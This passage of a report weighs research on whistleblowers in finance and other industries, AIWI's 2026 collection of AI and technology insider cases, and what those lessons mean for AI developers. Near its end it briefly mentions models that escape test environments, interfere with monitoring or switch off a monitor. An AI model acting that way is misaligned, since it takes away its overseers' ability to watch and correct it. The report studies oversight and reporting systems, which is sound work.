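| Dyck and colleagues | A count of who exposed each fraud, 1996–2004 | Employees 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, the SEC 7% | No |
| Call and colleagues | More than 650 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, with and without a whistleblower | Larger penalties, longer prison sentences and quicker proceedings when a whistleblower was involved | No, though the comparison adjusts for other differences between cases |
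| Wilde | Companies that faced whistleblower complaints between 2003 and 2010, compared with similar companies before and after | Less misreporting and less aggressive tax avoidance for at least two years | Partly |

Dyck and colleagues could count only the frauds that somebody exposed. Employees exposed 41% of these frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Rewards probably explain some of this gap, but health care differs from other industries in many other ways. In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that employee claimed to have been fired, forced out or given a significantly different job.

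An early draft by Call and colleagues estimated that fraud cases involving whistleblowers ended, on average, with roughly $90 million more in penalties per company and about two more years in prison for the executives responsible than cases without them. Whistleblowers may have provided better evidence, but they may also have been more likely to report the worst frauds. The researchers adjusted for the size of the fraud and other features they could measure, which reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

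Wilde's before-and-after comparison is stronger because similar companies should have improved too if companies in general were becoming more honest. But whistleblowers don't appear at companies at random. A company whose accounts have become unusually bad may improve anyway, for example because it replaces its finance chief. The study is good evidence that better behavior follows complaints, and moderate evidence that complaints cause it. Like Stubben and Welch's study of hotlines, it measures ordinary corporate misconduct, not rare disasters.

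Philip Berger and Heemin Lee come closer to a causal answer in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by the 2010 law with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud fell by roughly 12–22% in the newly exposed group relative to the others. This estimate measures the deterrent effect of the whole program, so it doesn't show what any single report achieves.

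### AIWI's collection of AI and technology cases

AIWI chose its 22 published cases, six of them with named insiders, from more than 70 that it found. The Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026) dates the collection to March 12. Two of the named cases are Frances Haugen's and Daniel Kokotajlo's. These are the other four, as AIWI describes them:

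| Insider | Concern | What followed at the company | What happened to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Resigned after about a month of asking questions inside |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of research on the risks of language models | Google reorganized its work on AI ethics | Lost her job |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Poor safety precautions and the Autopilot driving system | A recall of two million vehicles | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed |
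| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualized output from an image generator | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale | Still works at Microsoft |

When AIWI announced the collection, it said that some form of company-level change followed in every named case. However, its category of company impact includes increased scrutiny by the public or regulators, so a company that came under scrutiny but changed nothing would count. AIWI also cautions that it is uncertain how effective the changes were.

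It is also hard to tell how much each insider contributed. Poulson resigned during a wider protest by Google's staff. The US road-safety regulator opened its investigation of Autopilot in 2021 because of a series of crashes, so the recall might have happened without Krupski. The connection is more direct in Jones's case, because Microsoft changed the product he had complained about.

The announcement also says that the insiders tried internal channels first, but AIWI's own case summaries list only external channels for Haugen and Kokotajlo. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies, but didn't ask the companies for their side.

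The 16 anonymous cases, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI, tend to contain more operational detail than public resignations do. In April 2025, for example, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that it tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. Some cases have little to do with safety, such as one about slow progress on a data center project. The removal of Meta's rules on chatbots and children is the clearest change to follow from any of the 16. Journalists chose which tips to publish, so the collection can't show how many anonymous warnings had no effect.

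### What carries over to AI

The evidence from other industries is most useful to an AI insider whose concern is about a specific defect. Investigators can recover a rocket joint or read a flight recorder after an accident, and they can often examine similar evidence after an AI incident. For example, they could use the logs of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face to establish what the models did and which safeguard failed. They can't yet establish whether a forecast about superintelligence is right, so there is no comparable record of how often such warnings prove correct.

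The Challenger engineers were uncertain too, so uncertainty sets AI apart less than it might seem to. Before the accident, NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy cited 24 successful flights as evidence. But even if each flight had carried a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 62% (0.98^24). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". An AI company that has released two dozen models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake. If managers ask a tester to prove that a model will cause harm, the tester should check whether the company's safety framework instead requires proof that it won't.

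AI differs from these industries much more in what the authorities can do. Millstone's reactors stayed shut because they needed the NRC's permission to run, and the FAA could ground the 737 MAX. An American developer generally needs no license to release a model. An insider with evidence as good as Galatis's might persuade California's attorney general to investigate a breach, but might not be able to get the model withdrawn.

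Even industries with licensing need insiders who speak up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had delegated nearly 90% of its certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA were supposed to serve the regulator, but their careers depended on Boeing. AI auditors whom developers choose and pay could face a similar conflict, and insiders may be the only people who notice.

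The other big difference is speed. Galatis took about three years to get results. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so most of those whistleblowers could still help end it even if they waited months to report it. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. The Challenger launch is a better comparison for an insider with six weeks or less. The engineers needed a way to directly reach the person who could stop the launch, but Reinartz kept the matter from going higher. An AI developer could prevent this by requiring that any tester's written objection go straight to whoever approves the release, with no manager able to hold it back.

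Rewards would be harder to copy from finance. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps more than the 10–30% that the SEC pays. But the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, while a researcher can have millions of dollars in unvested equity. Penalties would have to be much larger for a reward to match that. Even then, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

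A confidential system for near misses is more promising, now that models sometimes escape test environments or interfere with monitoring. But pilots value the FAA's immunity because the FAA can take away their licenses. AI engineers have no licenses to lose and mostly fear their employers, so they would need protection from dismissal. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because perhaps ten people know that a particular model switched off a particular monitor, whereas thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. The system could delay its public summaries and combine incidents from several companies, while sending urgent warnings to the other developers immediately.
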